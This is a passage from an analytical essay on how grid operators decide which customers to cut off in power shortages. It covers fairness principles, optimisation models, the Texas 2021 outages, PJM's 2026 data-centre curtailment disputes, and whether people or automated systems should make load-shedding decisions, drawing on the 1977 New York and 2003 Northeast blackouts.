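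The British plan places a greater burden on people who need electricity to stay alive, but it also lets them know when to charge a battery or go to a relative's house. Entergy's ranking keeps more of the important places running, but customers don't know whether they are next. Both methods need time. The British rota is meant for emergencies that ministers can foresee, and the code does not guarantee anyone protection when operators have to disconnect demand suddenly. In New Orleans, Entergy's operators abandoned their ranking within minutes.

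### What counts as a fair order

Equal turns make most sense among people who have no special claim to be spared. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argues that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, a lottery is fairer than just picking someone, because it gives everyone a chance. A rota is fairer still, since everyone gets a share of the power. But three hours without heating on a January evening are worse than three hours on a spring night, so a fair rota has to share out the bad hours as well as the total number of hours.

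A power company that wants to minimise total harm will stop rotating outages equally whenever some customers have more to lose than others. If it measures harm by the value of lost load, it will usually cut off homes before businesses, and the same homes in every emergency.

Giving priority to the worst off handles the ventilator patient's case better, and almost everyone accepts some version of it, but it is hard to decide where the protected list should end. Hospitals obviously belong on it, but there are decent arguments for cold stores, phone masts, prisons and sewage pumps too. Each addition lengthens everyone else's outages, as the formula above shows. If the list covers most of the network, a large cut has to include some of the customers on it, so none of them can count on keeping power.

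Contracts avoid much of this, because a factory that sells its right to uninterrupted power has agreed to be cut off first. But if the factory makes oxygen for hospitals or pumps gas to a power station, its shutdown will also hurt people who never agreed to the contract. Paying customers to accept outages would also attract poor households, for whom a small payment is worth more, and some would probably sell protection they badly need.

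The remaining principle is that whoever caused the shortage should bear it. This appeals to people whose bills rise and whose supply becomes less reliable after a very large customer connects. But it is hard to say who caused a shortage, because a shortage is the difference between total demand and total supply. If demand exceeds supply by 1,000 MW, switching off 1,000 MW of old demand solves the problem just as well as switching off 1,000 MW of new demand, and there is no physical reason to say that the newcomer caused it. One can still blame a customer who knew that supply was tight and connected anyway, or the owner of a power station that failed in the cold, but the owner uses too little power for cutting it off to help.

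A sensible order probably cuts off paid volunteers first, then rotates outages equally among ordinary customers, and keeps a short list of protected customers. The written plans of Entergy and Britain are both close to this. Neither gives much weight to who is responsible for the shortage, which is the principle at issue in the dispute over data centres.

### Building fairness into the calculation

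Power companies can calculate the trade-off for wildfire shutoffs because they have time to plan. In dry, windy weather a damaged power line can start a fire, so companies in California and elsewhere switch off risky lines beforehand. Customers who depend on those lines lose power even if there is plenty of generation. In late October 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric, which serves much of northern California, cut off more than 900,000 customer accounts this way.

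Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald (2021), in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages Through Optimized Power Shut-Offs*, treat the choice of lines as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the program chooses which lines to leave on so as to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{D}{D_{\text{total}}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{R}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $D$ is the demand served and $R$ is the fire risk from the lines left on, each divided by its total with every line in service. The parameter $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the program ignores fire risk, to 1, where it ignores outages. The objective doesn't distinguish between communities, so the program will cut off the same town all season if that town is at the end of a risky line.

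Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, point out that switching off many different combinations of power lines may reduce fire risk by about the same amount while cutting off different communities. They add fairness to the objective of the optimization that chooses the lines, and solve it repeatedly through a season so that it can account for who has already lost power. They tested this on a synthetic grid placed in the southwestern United States, using real Californian demand and 2021 fire-risk forecasts. They compared several ways of promoting fairness and found that outages could be shared much more evenly with limited effect on the system's overall performance.

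Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024) impose fairness as a constraint instead, in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*. Let $x_i$ be the load shed in district $i$, with $n$ districts in all. The constraint is

$$(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt{n})\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2} \;\le\; \textstyle\sum_i x_i$$

The sum on the right is the total load shed. For a given total, the square root on the left is smallest when every district sheds the same amount, and it grows as the shedding becomes more concentrated. Any division satisfies the constraint when $\varepsilon$ is 0, but only an exactly equal one does when $\varepsilon$ is 1. The researchers tried the method on a damaged transmission network.

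A small example shows what the constraint costs. Operators need to take 60 MW off an overloaded line that feeds two districts of equal size. Each megawatt they shed in district A relieves the line by a full megawatt, but a megawatt shed in district B relieves it by only half a megawatt, because B draws some of its power by another route. These are the cheapest solutions at four settings of $\varepsilon$:

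| Fairness setting $\varepsilon$ | Shed in A | Shed in B | Total shed | Extra load lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW | – |
| 0.47 | 54 MW | 12 MW | 66 MW | 10% |
| 0.72 | 50 MW | 20 MW | 70 MW | 17% |
| 1 | 40 MW | 40 MW | 80 MW | 33% |

The last column shows how much extra load must be shed to divide the cuts more equally. Moving from complete inequality to a 50–20 split adds 10 MW, and moving from there to equality adds another 10 MW. Residents of A might reasonably object to any row but the last, since they would bear a larger share of the cuts only because they live where the line is. Residents of B might object that choosing the last row means cutting 20 MW more load for the sake of equality. An engineer can calculate the table but has no special authority to choose a row.

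Fairness can reduce the total benefit much more when there are more districts. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) considered a rule that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. If $n$ parties could each do equally well when given priority, the rule can lose up to $1 - 4n/(n+1)^2$ of the total benefit. The maximum loss is 11 percent for two parties and 67 percent for ten, but the wildfire results suggest that the loss is usually smaller on real grids.

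In an area-wide shortage, where location hardly matters, sharing the cuts equally should require almost no extra load shedding. Both districts in the example can shed 30 MW without any extra load being lost. Physical constraints can therefore justify an unequal outage when a line is overloaded, but not when the whole grid is short of generation.

### Texas, February 2021

The outages in Texas in February 2021 were extremely unequal, even though the whole grid was short of generation. Severe cold had raised demand for heating and frozen equipment at power stations and gas wells. Shortly after midnight on 15 February, generators were failing faster than operators at ERCOT could replace them. ERCOT declared the first level of emergency at 12:15 a.m. and the second at 1:07. At about 1:20 its operators declared the third and ordered companies to shed 1,000 MW.

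The first load-shedding order wasn't enough. More generators tripped, and frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective equipment could have disconnected many of the remaining generators and blacked out the state. Frequency bottomed out at about 59.30 Hz, barely above the 59.3 Hz at which Texas relays start cutting load automatically. ERCOT's human operators kept raising the order, which reached 10,500 MW by about 2 a.m. Their orders probably saved the grid with a few minutes to spare.

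ERCOT ordered load-shedding for about 70 hours, and at the worst point the order reached 20,000 MW. In *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC (2021) describe this as the largest manually controlled load-shedding event in US history. They report that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days.

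ERCOT set the total and divided it among companies by their share of demand. The companies were supposed to rotate the outages, but many couldn't. ERCOT estimated that demand would have peaked at roughly 77,000 MW without the cuts, so the 20,000 MW cut was about 26 percent of demand. Texas also required companies to keep at least 25 percent of load on under-frequency relays, and they generally left those feeders on, since a feeder that is already off cannot help if frequency collapses. If critical customers took up another 35 percent (an illustrative figure), 40 percent would have been left to rotate, and each of those feeders would have been off about two-thirds of the time. If critical customers took up half the load, every remaining feeder would have had to stay off. Austin Energy, the city-owned company, could not rotate outages because it had already cut every feeder it considered available.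 Offices in downtown Austin and Houston stayed lit overnight, partly because they shared circuits with critical sites.

The British rota would have spread the Texas cut over 90 percent of demand. Even if the shortage had stayed at 26 percent for all 70 hours, each block would have been off for about 20 hours, in three-hour turns. This estimate assumes British feeders and a day's warning, neither of which Texas had, but it suggests that much of the suffering came from how the companies divided the shortage.

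The lists also left out many of the electrically powered wells, processing plants and compressors that supply gas to power stations. Owners could ask their electricity company to treat a site as critical, but many had never filed the form. Operators therefore cut power to some of these sites, which reduced generation further and led to more load-shedding. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (University of Texas at Austin Energy Institute, 2021) found that 67 electricity meters belonged to sites in the fuel supply chain that had also enrolled in an ERCOT programme paying customers to switch off in an emergency. The owners had agreed to this without the consent of the people who depended on the gas.

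The Energy Institute also found that gas supplies to some power stations had begun to fail days before the load-shedding, so the mistaken cuts made the shortage worse but did not start it. Later in 2021, Texas's legislature passed Senate Bill 3 in response, which ordered the state's electricity and gas regulators to identify critical gas facilities, so state law now partly determines whether a compressor station keeps its power.

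Texas's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm. It attributed 161 to extreme cold, 19 to carbon monoxide poisoning, 10 to fires, and most of the rest to existing illness or road accidents. BuzzFeed News (2021) compared deaths in the worst week with the number expected and estimated 702 excess deaths (range 426 to 978). Neither figure isolates the effect of load-shedding, since some people would have died of cold even with the power on, and storm damage caused some of the outages.

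Several researchers have asked whether poorer or minority districts suffered more. In *Frozen Out in Texas*, Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues (2021) used satellite images of lights at night. They found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white areas, and that income alone did not explain the difference. In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm of 2021 and its managed power outage*, Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) inferred outages from mobile-phone activity in the county that includes Houston. They found that low-income and minority groups had more extensive and longer outages.

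The two studies agree about ethnicity but differ on how much income mattered, and their methods leave some doubt about both findings. Satellite images don't show whether an operator switched off a feeder or ice brought it down, and phone activity also falls when people leave home. Neither study shows that anyone chose districts by ethnicity. The pattern could also arise if hospitals and office districts are closer to some communities than to others, because a ranking based only on critical customers would then protect those communities too. That would still be a reason to change the list, because a company can check in advance who lives on the feeders it plans to cut.

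### Data centres and the front of the queue

A large data centre can use as much power as a city. Cutting off one that draws 300 MW frees enough power for about 167,000 homes at 1.8 kW each. Many data centres have their own generators, so they can leave the grid without shutting down. On the least-harm principle, a data centre with a working generator should be cut off very early, since the harm is mostly the cost of fuel. One without a generator is harder to rank, because it may be running a hospital's records or an emergency call system.

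Texas decided by law, before any particular emergency, that operators would be able to cut off data centres along with other customers. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, applies to customers with a demand of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid company disconnect them during load-shedding, with exceptions for critical sites. If an emergency is near and other measures have run out, ERCOT can also have large customers reduce their demand or switch to backup generators.

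PJM, which coordinates the grid in several East Coast and Midwestern states, tried a stronger measure through its own rules after its reserves had fallen short of target as demand from data centres grew. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), PJM offered to let new data centres connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to be cut off first when power ran short. Data centres that brought their own supply would not face this condition.

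The bargain has considerable merit. It lets a developer connect sooner, in return for a risk that the developer can guard against with generators, and it does not make supply less reliable for existing customers. Some participants in an earlier case wanted PJM to go further, arguing that it can and must refuse to connect large data centres until it has enough generation to serve them, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the company's markets for abuse, had asked FERC to rule that PJM may add such customers only when it can serve them reliably. FERC refused, NYSRC (2026) notes, because the monitor had not met its burden of showing that PJM's existing rules were unjust or that PJM was breaking them.

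FERC was pressing for new rules. In an order to PJM on 18 June 2026, FERC (2026) described "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large new customers while keeping the grid reliable and affordable. According to the law firm White & Case, this and similar orders gave regional grid companies sixty days to justify their existing terms or propose changes. Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that one commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the companies failed to act.

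On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, mainly because it found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On jurisdiction, the commissioners relied on the Federal Power Act, which gives FERC authority over wholesale sales and, they wrote, leaves other sales, "most notably any retail sale", to the states alone (quoted in SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). A data centre that buys power from its local company is a retail customer. FERC did let PJM change how it tracks large new users, according to Breslin (2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

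The worry about discrimination follows from the problem with blaming newcomers. Two identical data centres on the same street put the same strain on the grid, but under PJM's plan the one that connected later would lose power first. PJM's defenders can reply that the two differ because the later one connected when everybody knew supply was short, and it could have brought its own generation. That reply seems reasonable if the customer chose freely. It is weaker if new generation takes so long to build that the customer can only accept interruptions or not open.

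The forecasts behind the shortage were also unstable. PJM had planned a separate emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply. After local companies lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase might shrink to 630 MW, as Howland (2026) reported in November in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If most of the expected data centres never arrive, a rule that cuts them off first will have less load to cut, and ordinary customers will need less protection from them. There was also a dispute over who would pay for the purchase. FERC had approved only part of that plan, and PJM postponed it over the question of cost, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

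New Jersey's utility regulator argued in the market monitor's case that state oversight would be insufficient because a large customer can affect costs and reliability across the whole region, RTO Insider reported. A state that hosts data centres and exempts them from curtailment gets the tax revenue, but a shortage can spread to its neighbours. Texas largely avoids this problem because most of its grid lies within the state and outside FERC's authority over wholesale rates, so its legislature can write one rule for nearly everyone affected.

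Two days after FERC's decision, PJM asked the federal government for emergency powers. Demand was about to rise while many generators and transmission lines were out of service for autumn maintenance. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced the resulting Order 202-26-50, which ran from 13 to 16 October. The order directed PJM to run specified power stations. It also allowed PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort, during or just before declaring the highest level of energy emergency, when operators are cutting off firm load or are about to.

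The department had used the same power in May. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records a three-day order authorising PJM to deploy backup generation "at data centers and other major facilities". PJM had expected more than 40 GW of power stations to be offline for maintenance on the first day, according to Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads*. The order allowed PJM to curtail only large customers with backup generation, and only as the last step before rolling blackouts. The October announcement refers to backup generation but does not single out data centres.

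These orders achieve part of what FERC refused to let PJM write into its permanent rules, but they rest on a different legal power, the Energy Secretary's emergency authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events in which the department used that authority between 2000 and 1 October 2026, of which 23 were weather-related. The orders are also easier to defend on grounds of harm, since a customer with a running generator still has electricity, though the neighbours may have to breathe diesel exhaust. But an emergency power is a poor substitute for a settled rule, because companies schedule maintenance every spring and autumn, and developers deciding whether to buy generators need to know what will be allowed beyond the current week.

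Large customers also create a technical problem when they disconnect. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia switched to backup power moments after a transmission line fault, without any order from an operator. NERC's review found that the sudden loss of demand pushed up frequency and voltage. Operators who cut off data centres first would have to do it in stages and know how much load each site will drop.

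PJM and the other regional companies filed new proposals with FERC on 16 November. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that PJM wants to study requests from large customers and new generators in a single one-year review. This would let it see whether supply is keeping up with demand before it agrees to connect either. Other companies concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and greater cost transparency.

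*What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026) reports that state politicians who campaigned on energy prices and limits on data centres won office in PJM's region in November and will help write the curtailment rules. If PJM runs short of power before those rules exist, its operators can call on customers with interruptible contracts and, if the Energy Secretary issues another order, on backup generators. If that is not enough, they will have to cut ordinary feeders, following the local companies' rankings.

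## The arguments for keeping the decision with people, and the case against

When a grid company has to cut off ordinary customers by hand, one operator gives the order and another opens the breakers. Neither operator is technically necessary, because a computer could send the same commands faster, and relays already disconnect whole districts automatically.

Some researchers who design control-room software still want people to keep the decision. Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, France's transmission company, argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that running a large, critical grid takes coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, which only people can reasonably provide today. They want software to advise operators, who would keep the final say. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), Sharma and Pursiainen would let machines act alone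 where people are physically too slow, for instance to stop a cascade, but would require a person's approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service.

At least five separate arguments support keeping load-shedding decisions with people. Some require a person in the control room at the moment of the cut, while others require only that a person wrote the rule.

### Five arguments for a human decision

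The accountability argument is that if a company deliberately cuts off a neighbourhood and somebody dies, someone has to explain the decision and accept blame if it was wrong. Software cannot do this, so a person has to decide.

This follows only if the person who answers for a cut must also be the one who makes it on the day, which is doubtful. When a relay disconnects a feeder, a bereaved family can ask which engineer chose that feeder and who approved the setting. Those people made the decision months earlier and can still defend it. Sharma and Pursiainen worry, with more reason, that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. An engineer who sets a relay to trip at 48.8 Hz knows what it will do, but one who approves a learned model that picks feeders from thousands of measurements may not have foreseen a particular choice and could sincerely deny having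 made it. The case for having a person approve each cut is therefore stronger when the software is less predictable.

A second argument for leaving the decision to people is legitimacy. The company owes the people it cuts off a decision by someone with the authority to make it, and society has given that authority to operators and officials, not to software.

But a rule can have authority, just as a single decision can. Once ministers have started Britain's rota, a household in the next block has no obvious grounds to complain that nobody considered its individual case. It would have more reason to complain if an operator had picked its street on a hunch, since nobody elected the operator. A hospital or a dialysis patient may deserve a hearing, but it has to happen when the company draws up its list, because there is no time during an emergency, whoever decides.

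The argument from value conflict is that software needs an objective to optimise when it chooses which feeders to disconnect, but people disagree about whether to minimise cost, share outages equally or protect the worst off. Without an agreed objective, a person has to use judgement instead.

Handing the choice to an operator does not resolve this disagreement. An operator with twenty minutes to cut 500 MW also has to favour some values over others, and nobody agreed to that operator's values either. A regulator or legislature can at least settle on a compromise in public and change it later. The operator would then decide only the conflicts that the rule-makers did not foresee, such as when the only two feeders that would help each supply a protected site.

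The argument from context is that operators should choose because they have information the model lacks, and some of it changes which cut is best. A hospital may have phoned to say that its generator won't start, or a repair crew may be working on a line that the software treats as available. Marot and colleagues add that operators know their own area's equipment and electrical behaviour in depth, and can need months of training to learn another area.

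However, operators don't always know more than the model. In May 2025, Entergy's operators and their software both indicated that rerouting power would relieve the overload near New Orleans without cutting anyone off. MISO had agreed earlier that day, but shortly before ordering the load-shedding, it found from its own wider-area model that rerouting would leave voltage problems. Entergy's operators had local knowledge but didn't know about these problems, which led MISO to order the load-shedding. Companies can also move some local knowledge into software, for example by having hospitals report generator failures to a database that the load-shedding tool reads. The argument from local knowledge is strongest when the information arrived in the last few minutes and nobody has had time to enter it.

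The last of the five arguments is that people should decide in the worst emergencies because these don't resemble a learned model's training data. The model is reliable only in situations that do, while people can reason about things they have never seen. Sharma and Pursiainen, who hold a version of this view, warn that a system facing truly new conditions may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

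Marot and colleagues described the deep learning of 2020 as fast intuition that could not reason about causes. That is no longer true of the strongest AI models, which can work through unfamiliar problems at length, but it still fits the small, specialised networks that could choose a feeder in a fraction of a second. An ordinary frequency relay doesn't have this problem because it doesn't learn from data.

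The most doubtful premise is that people will judge well in an emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and information overload degrade human judgement in a crisis too. Cascades are so rare that an operator may never have handled one, in which case the emergency is outside the operator's training as well. This went badly in two famous blackouts.

### Who has the authority to shed load

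North American rules place the duty to act on companies and coordinators, and only indirectly on people. The table lists NERC's main requirements as they stood when New Orleans lost power in May 2025.

| Standard | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001-6, R1 | Transmission companies | Act to keep their area reliable, directly or by instructing others |
| TOP-001-6, R12 | Transmission companies | Never exceed an identified critical limit for longer than the time allowed, usually 30 minutes |
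| IRO-009-2, R3 | Regional coordinators | Act, or direct others to act, so that any breach of such a limit ends in time |
| IRO-001-4, R2 | Transmission and distribution companies, among others | Follow the coordinator's instruction unless it is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements |
| EOP-011-4 | Transmission companies, among others | Keep an emergency plan that includes manual load-shedding by operators |
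| PER-003-2 | Coordinators, transmission companies and balancing authorities | Staff their real-time desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate |

NERC uses "Transmission Operator" for a company and "System Operator" for the person on shift. It defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command from operating personnel, which implies that a person gives it. But NERC's rules don't reserve load-shedding for people, since other standards require relays to do it.

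Company procedures then define what this authority covers for the person on shift. Under Entergy's procedure, transmission staff are to act immediately when a critical limit is breached, with measures "up to and including shedding firm load".

The exceptions in IRO-001-4 do not cover disagreement, so an operator who thinks the coordinator has misread the situation must still comply. Entergy believes that its operators may question an instruction first, and cites the team that drafted the standard, which said that nothing in the requirement prevents this. But Entergy's staff were unsure on the day whether they could. MISO had told them to shed 500 MW "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas" without naming any substations, and staff in the transmission room passed on this wording unchanged. Staff in the distribution room replied that another company, Cleco, controlled the load in Slidell.

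It was also unclear whether the 30-minute rule applied. Relief came 33 minutes after the order. Entergy argues that the rule did not bind it because MISO had identified the limit only that afternoon, leaving Entergy no chance to prepare a plan. NERC and its regional councils had concluded in 2024 that companies needed more guidance on such cases.

### New York, July 1977

On the night of 13 July 1977, Con Edison, the company that supplies New York City, lost its entire network. More than 8 million people were without power for 5 to 25 hours. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978) reconstructs the preceding hour from recorded phone calls, company records and interviews.

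At 8:37 p.m., lightning hit two high-voltage lines. Con Edison lost 1,310 MW of supply, partly because of a design error in a relay circuit. Connections to neighbouring companies made up the difference, and the grid remained stable. The operator on shift waited eight minutes before calling for reserve generation, and most of the power stations responded more slowly than he expected.

At 8:56, lightning hit two more lines, and Con Edison lost its last connection to the northwest, which had been carrying 1,044 MW. The main line from the north was then carrying 1,356 MW against a short-time emergency rating of 1,016 MW, and the connection to New Jersey was carrying 907 MW against a rating of 717 MW. Under Con Edison's procedure, operators had five minutes to correct an overload of this kind.

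The operator apparently did not know that the northwest connection was open. The dispatcher at the New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's companies, seems to have known and assumed that the operator did too. The dispatcher asked Con Edison several times to shed load. The operator learned about the open connection at about 9:08, eleven minutes before the next line failed. In FERC's view, it should have been obvious from then on that he needed to shed at least 500 MW, about 8 percent of the load.

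The operator spent much of that time on the phone to his supervisor, who was at home. He suggested opening the overloaded line from the north, which would have pushed its power onto the other lines. The supervisor told him to lower the voltage instead, which could cover only about 150 MW of a shortfall of about 1,200 MW. While the operator described the state of the grid, the pool dispatcher and the operator on Long Island were trying to reach him.

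At 9:19 the line feeding power from the north failed, probably after sagging into a tree. The supervisor ordered load-shedding a minute later, but almost four minutes passed before anyone attempted it. Meanwhile, Long Island's operator had disconnected from Con Edison, with the dispatcher's agreement, to save his own network. The dispatcher had asked Con Edison to shed at least 600 MW, and someone there had said yes, but no load was shed.

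The last connection failed at 9:29, leaving Con Edison with 5,981 MW of load and 4,282 MW of generation. Within ten seconds, relays shed between 1,440 and 2,200 MW, roughly the size of the shortfall. But voltage swings tripped a generator carrying 844 MW, other generators then weakened and tripped, and by 9:36 the whole network had lost power. According to *Con Ed tells how it happened*, a summary of the company's early account, the automatic system should have prevented the failure. Con Edison later admitted it had been wrong to rely on automatic load-shedding as its last line of defence.

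FERC concluded that the operator was unprepared and that his information and controls, though dated, were adequate. It held Con Edison's management responsible, partly because the company did not regularly test whether its operators could still handle an emergency. Con Edison responded by adding control-room staff, simplifying the load-shedding controls and testing operators regularly. It also moved to automatic load-shedding that would relieve an overloaded connection before the network broke away from its neighbours.

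### The Northeast blackout, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, began in northern Ohio, in the utility FirstEnergy's area. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that at 3:05 that afternoon the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

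FirstEnergy's computer problems had begun at 2:14. They disabled the control room alarms, and the operators did not notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's major lines failed after touching trees. Customers, power stations, neighbouring companies and MISO all phoned with signs of trouble, but the operators did not believe the reports of failed lines until 3:42. They rarely told one another what they had heard. One worked across the hall from the rest, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

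At about 3:45, the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. FirstEnergy still did not declare an emergency or shed any load. Smaller lines were already failing under the extra power, and just before 4:06 a fourth major line disconnected. After that, the cascade moved too fast for anyone to stop it.

The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. Shedding that load would have reduced the line's loading from 120 to 101 percent of its rating and raised the voltage at one end from 90.8 to 95.9 percent of normal. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much.

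FirstEnergy may not have been able to shed 1,500 MW in the 24 minutes after its operators accepted that lines had failed. It had no automatic scheme for this. Its manual plan was for generation shortages and depended largely on sending staff out to switch off groups of customers in rotation, because operators could open few of the breakers remotely. NERC later required FirstEnergy to develop the ability to shed 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an order from MISO or its own operator.

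MISO was FirstEnergy's coordinator, but FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO clear authority over it. MISO also had a limited view of FirstEnergy's network. The Task Force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway.

NERC then required at least five days of realistic emergency training for every operator responsible for the high-voltage grid in real time. The Task Force also asked for the reliability rules, which had been voluntary, to be made enforceable, and the US Congress provided for this in 2005.

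### Why the operators waited

Poor awareness explains most of the delay in Ohio. It also explains the first 12 minutes after the second lightning strike in New York, but not the next 11, when the operator knew that the connection was open and that other lines were badly overloaded. He had the authority to act, and Con Edison's procedures allowed him to call his supervisor but did not require it. By calling, he passed the decision to someone who knew less than he did. FERC concluded that companies should not let operators hand over the decision like this while equipment is overloaded beyond its short-time rating.

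Fear of blame is harder to establish. Neither inquiry identified an operator who thought load-shedding was necessary but held back to protect himself. The New York operator could have called home out of either fear or confusion. The Task Force did find that in earlier blackouts, operators had been willing to reduce power trades but reluctant to cut off customers. It recommended that legislators protect operators and companies from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines, and that regulators state publicly that such load-shedding is not a sign of failure.

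A small calculation shows why an operator might need this protection. Suppose load-shedding would withhold $S$ megawatt-hours from customers, a blackout would withhold $C$, and shedding lowers the probability of a blackout by $p$. An operator who wants to minimise the expected loss of energy should shed when

$$p > \frac{S}{C}$$

Cutting 600 MW in New York for two hours would have withheld 1,200 MWh. The blackout interrupted about 6,000 MW, and half of the customers were still without power after 17 hours. Allowing for lower demand overnight, the loss was roughly 50,000 MWh. Shedding would therefore have been worthwhile if it lowered the probability of collapse by more than 2.4 percentage points.

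If shedding load would remove a 10 percent risk of collapse, the operator should clearly shed. But in nine such cases out of ten, the grid would have survived anyway, and customers would see only an outage that prevented nothing. Marot and colleagues list outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by how it was made, among the biases that affect human decisions. An operator who expects to be judged this way has a reason to wait for more evidence, and by the time the evidence is conclusive, it may be too late to prevent a collapse.

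Operators sometimes shed load in time. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and the resulting disturbance cut off 2 million people across the western United States, Canada and Mexico. The next day, under similar conditions, voltage began to collapse around Boise, but the operator shed load by hand and contained the collapse. Seeing the same failure a day earlier presumably helped a great deal.

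In 2003, operators in New England cut about 500 MW of load roughly half an hour after their region separated from the rest of the eastern grid, which helped stabilise the region. ERCOT's operators in Texas also acted in time in 2021. These cases suggest that the failures in New York and Ohio were not inevitable, though we can't infer from them how often a typical operator would succeed.

### Other objections to human control

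Two operators with the same information may cut off different feeders, which is unfair if the difference depends only on who was on shift. Ranking the feeders or using a rota removes much of this inconsistency while leaving the decision with the operator. Software is more consistent, but this doesn't help homes that a cost-minimising program cuts off every time.

People are also biased. Marot and colleagues warn that operators can be overconfident, ignore bad news, and seek more information when it won't change what they should do. The long phone call in New York fits the last of these fairly well, although FERC did not describe it that way. An operator may also be slower to cut off a district where friends live. However, software that learns from past load-shedding may copy the biases of the people who did it. Marot and colleagues would use software to correct operators' mistakes by drawing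 attention to neglected facts and recommending actions. They acknowledge that operators could rely on it too much and lose the skills they need when it fails.

Human operators are too slow when frequency is collapsing within seconds. In New York and Ohio, though, the main problem was that nothing forced them to decide. They had more than 20 minutes, which is ample time to open breakers if the controls are ready.

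After the 1977 New York blackout, FERC proposed, as a partial remedy, a device that would disconnect any line that had been badly overloaded for five minutes. Operators would know they had to act before then. In New York this could have made things worse, because disconnecting the main line from the north would have overloaded the others. A timer that shed load instead would avoid this problem and still let the operator decide first, since it would act only if the operator had not.

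Automatic protection also depends on people, who can switch it off. Before the western blackout of August 1996, someone had taken an automatic safety scheme out of service. The Task Force estimated that the scheme would have reduced the loss from 28,000 MW to less than 7,200 MW.

A more political objection is that an institution whose managers neglect tree-trimming and training can blame the operator when the power goes out. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures.

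The emphasis shifted during the New York inquiries. Time's *Will the utility see the light?* reported that FERC's predecessor initially criticised both the design of Con Edison's network and the company's failure to shed load in time. FERC's later inquiry put more weight on operating mistakes and less on equipment. But it also blamed complacency at every level of the company, so having an operator at the desk did not shield managers from blame. The objection is a good reason not to put someone in the control room who lacks the information or power to change the outcome, but it does not justify removing an operator who has both.

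### Which arguments need a person on the day

The arguments from accountability, legitimacy and value conflict mainly support having people write the rules for load shedding. Officials with public authority should decide how to divide outages, and named people should approve the feeder lists and the automatic settings. These arguments don't require an operator to make the same choice again at the moment of the cut. Unpredictable software is an exception, because its authors cannot fully answer for choices they did not foresee. In that case, a company could have an operator approve each choice or use simpler software.

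Context and novelty are reasons to let an operator decide on the day, but only when the operator has time to think, has information that could change the decision, and is free to act on it. Restoration usually meets these conditions, and so does a shortage that develops over several hours. During such a shortage, an operator may learn that a cooling centre has opened on the feeder due to be disconnected next.

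The case for leaving the decision to a person is weakest when a critical line is overloaded and the only question is whether to shed load at all. In New York and Ohio, that question involved little conflict of values, since almost anyone would rather cut off a tenth of a city for two hours than all of it overnight. The operator may know a way to avoid the cut and should have the first few minutes to try it. If the line is still overloaded after that, the arguments for waiting longer are weak, and an automatic system should shed the load from a list that people have already approved.

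## Decisions made in advance and decisions made in the control room

A relay that disconnects a feeder at 48.8 Hz does so without a decision from the control room, because an engineer chose that frequency and that feeder, perhaps years earlier. Manual load-shedding also relies on earlier choices, such as how to rank the feeders and what counts as an emergency. Most load-shedding therefore combines decisions made in advance with decisions operators make on the day.

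People who decide in advance have time to simulate hundreds of failures, ask hospitals about their generators and hold a public consultation. But they have to guess which lines will be out of service, how hot it will be and who will have moved onto a feeder by then. An operator on shift knows much more about the day's conditions, but may have twenty minutes to act and only colleagues to consult.

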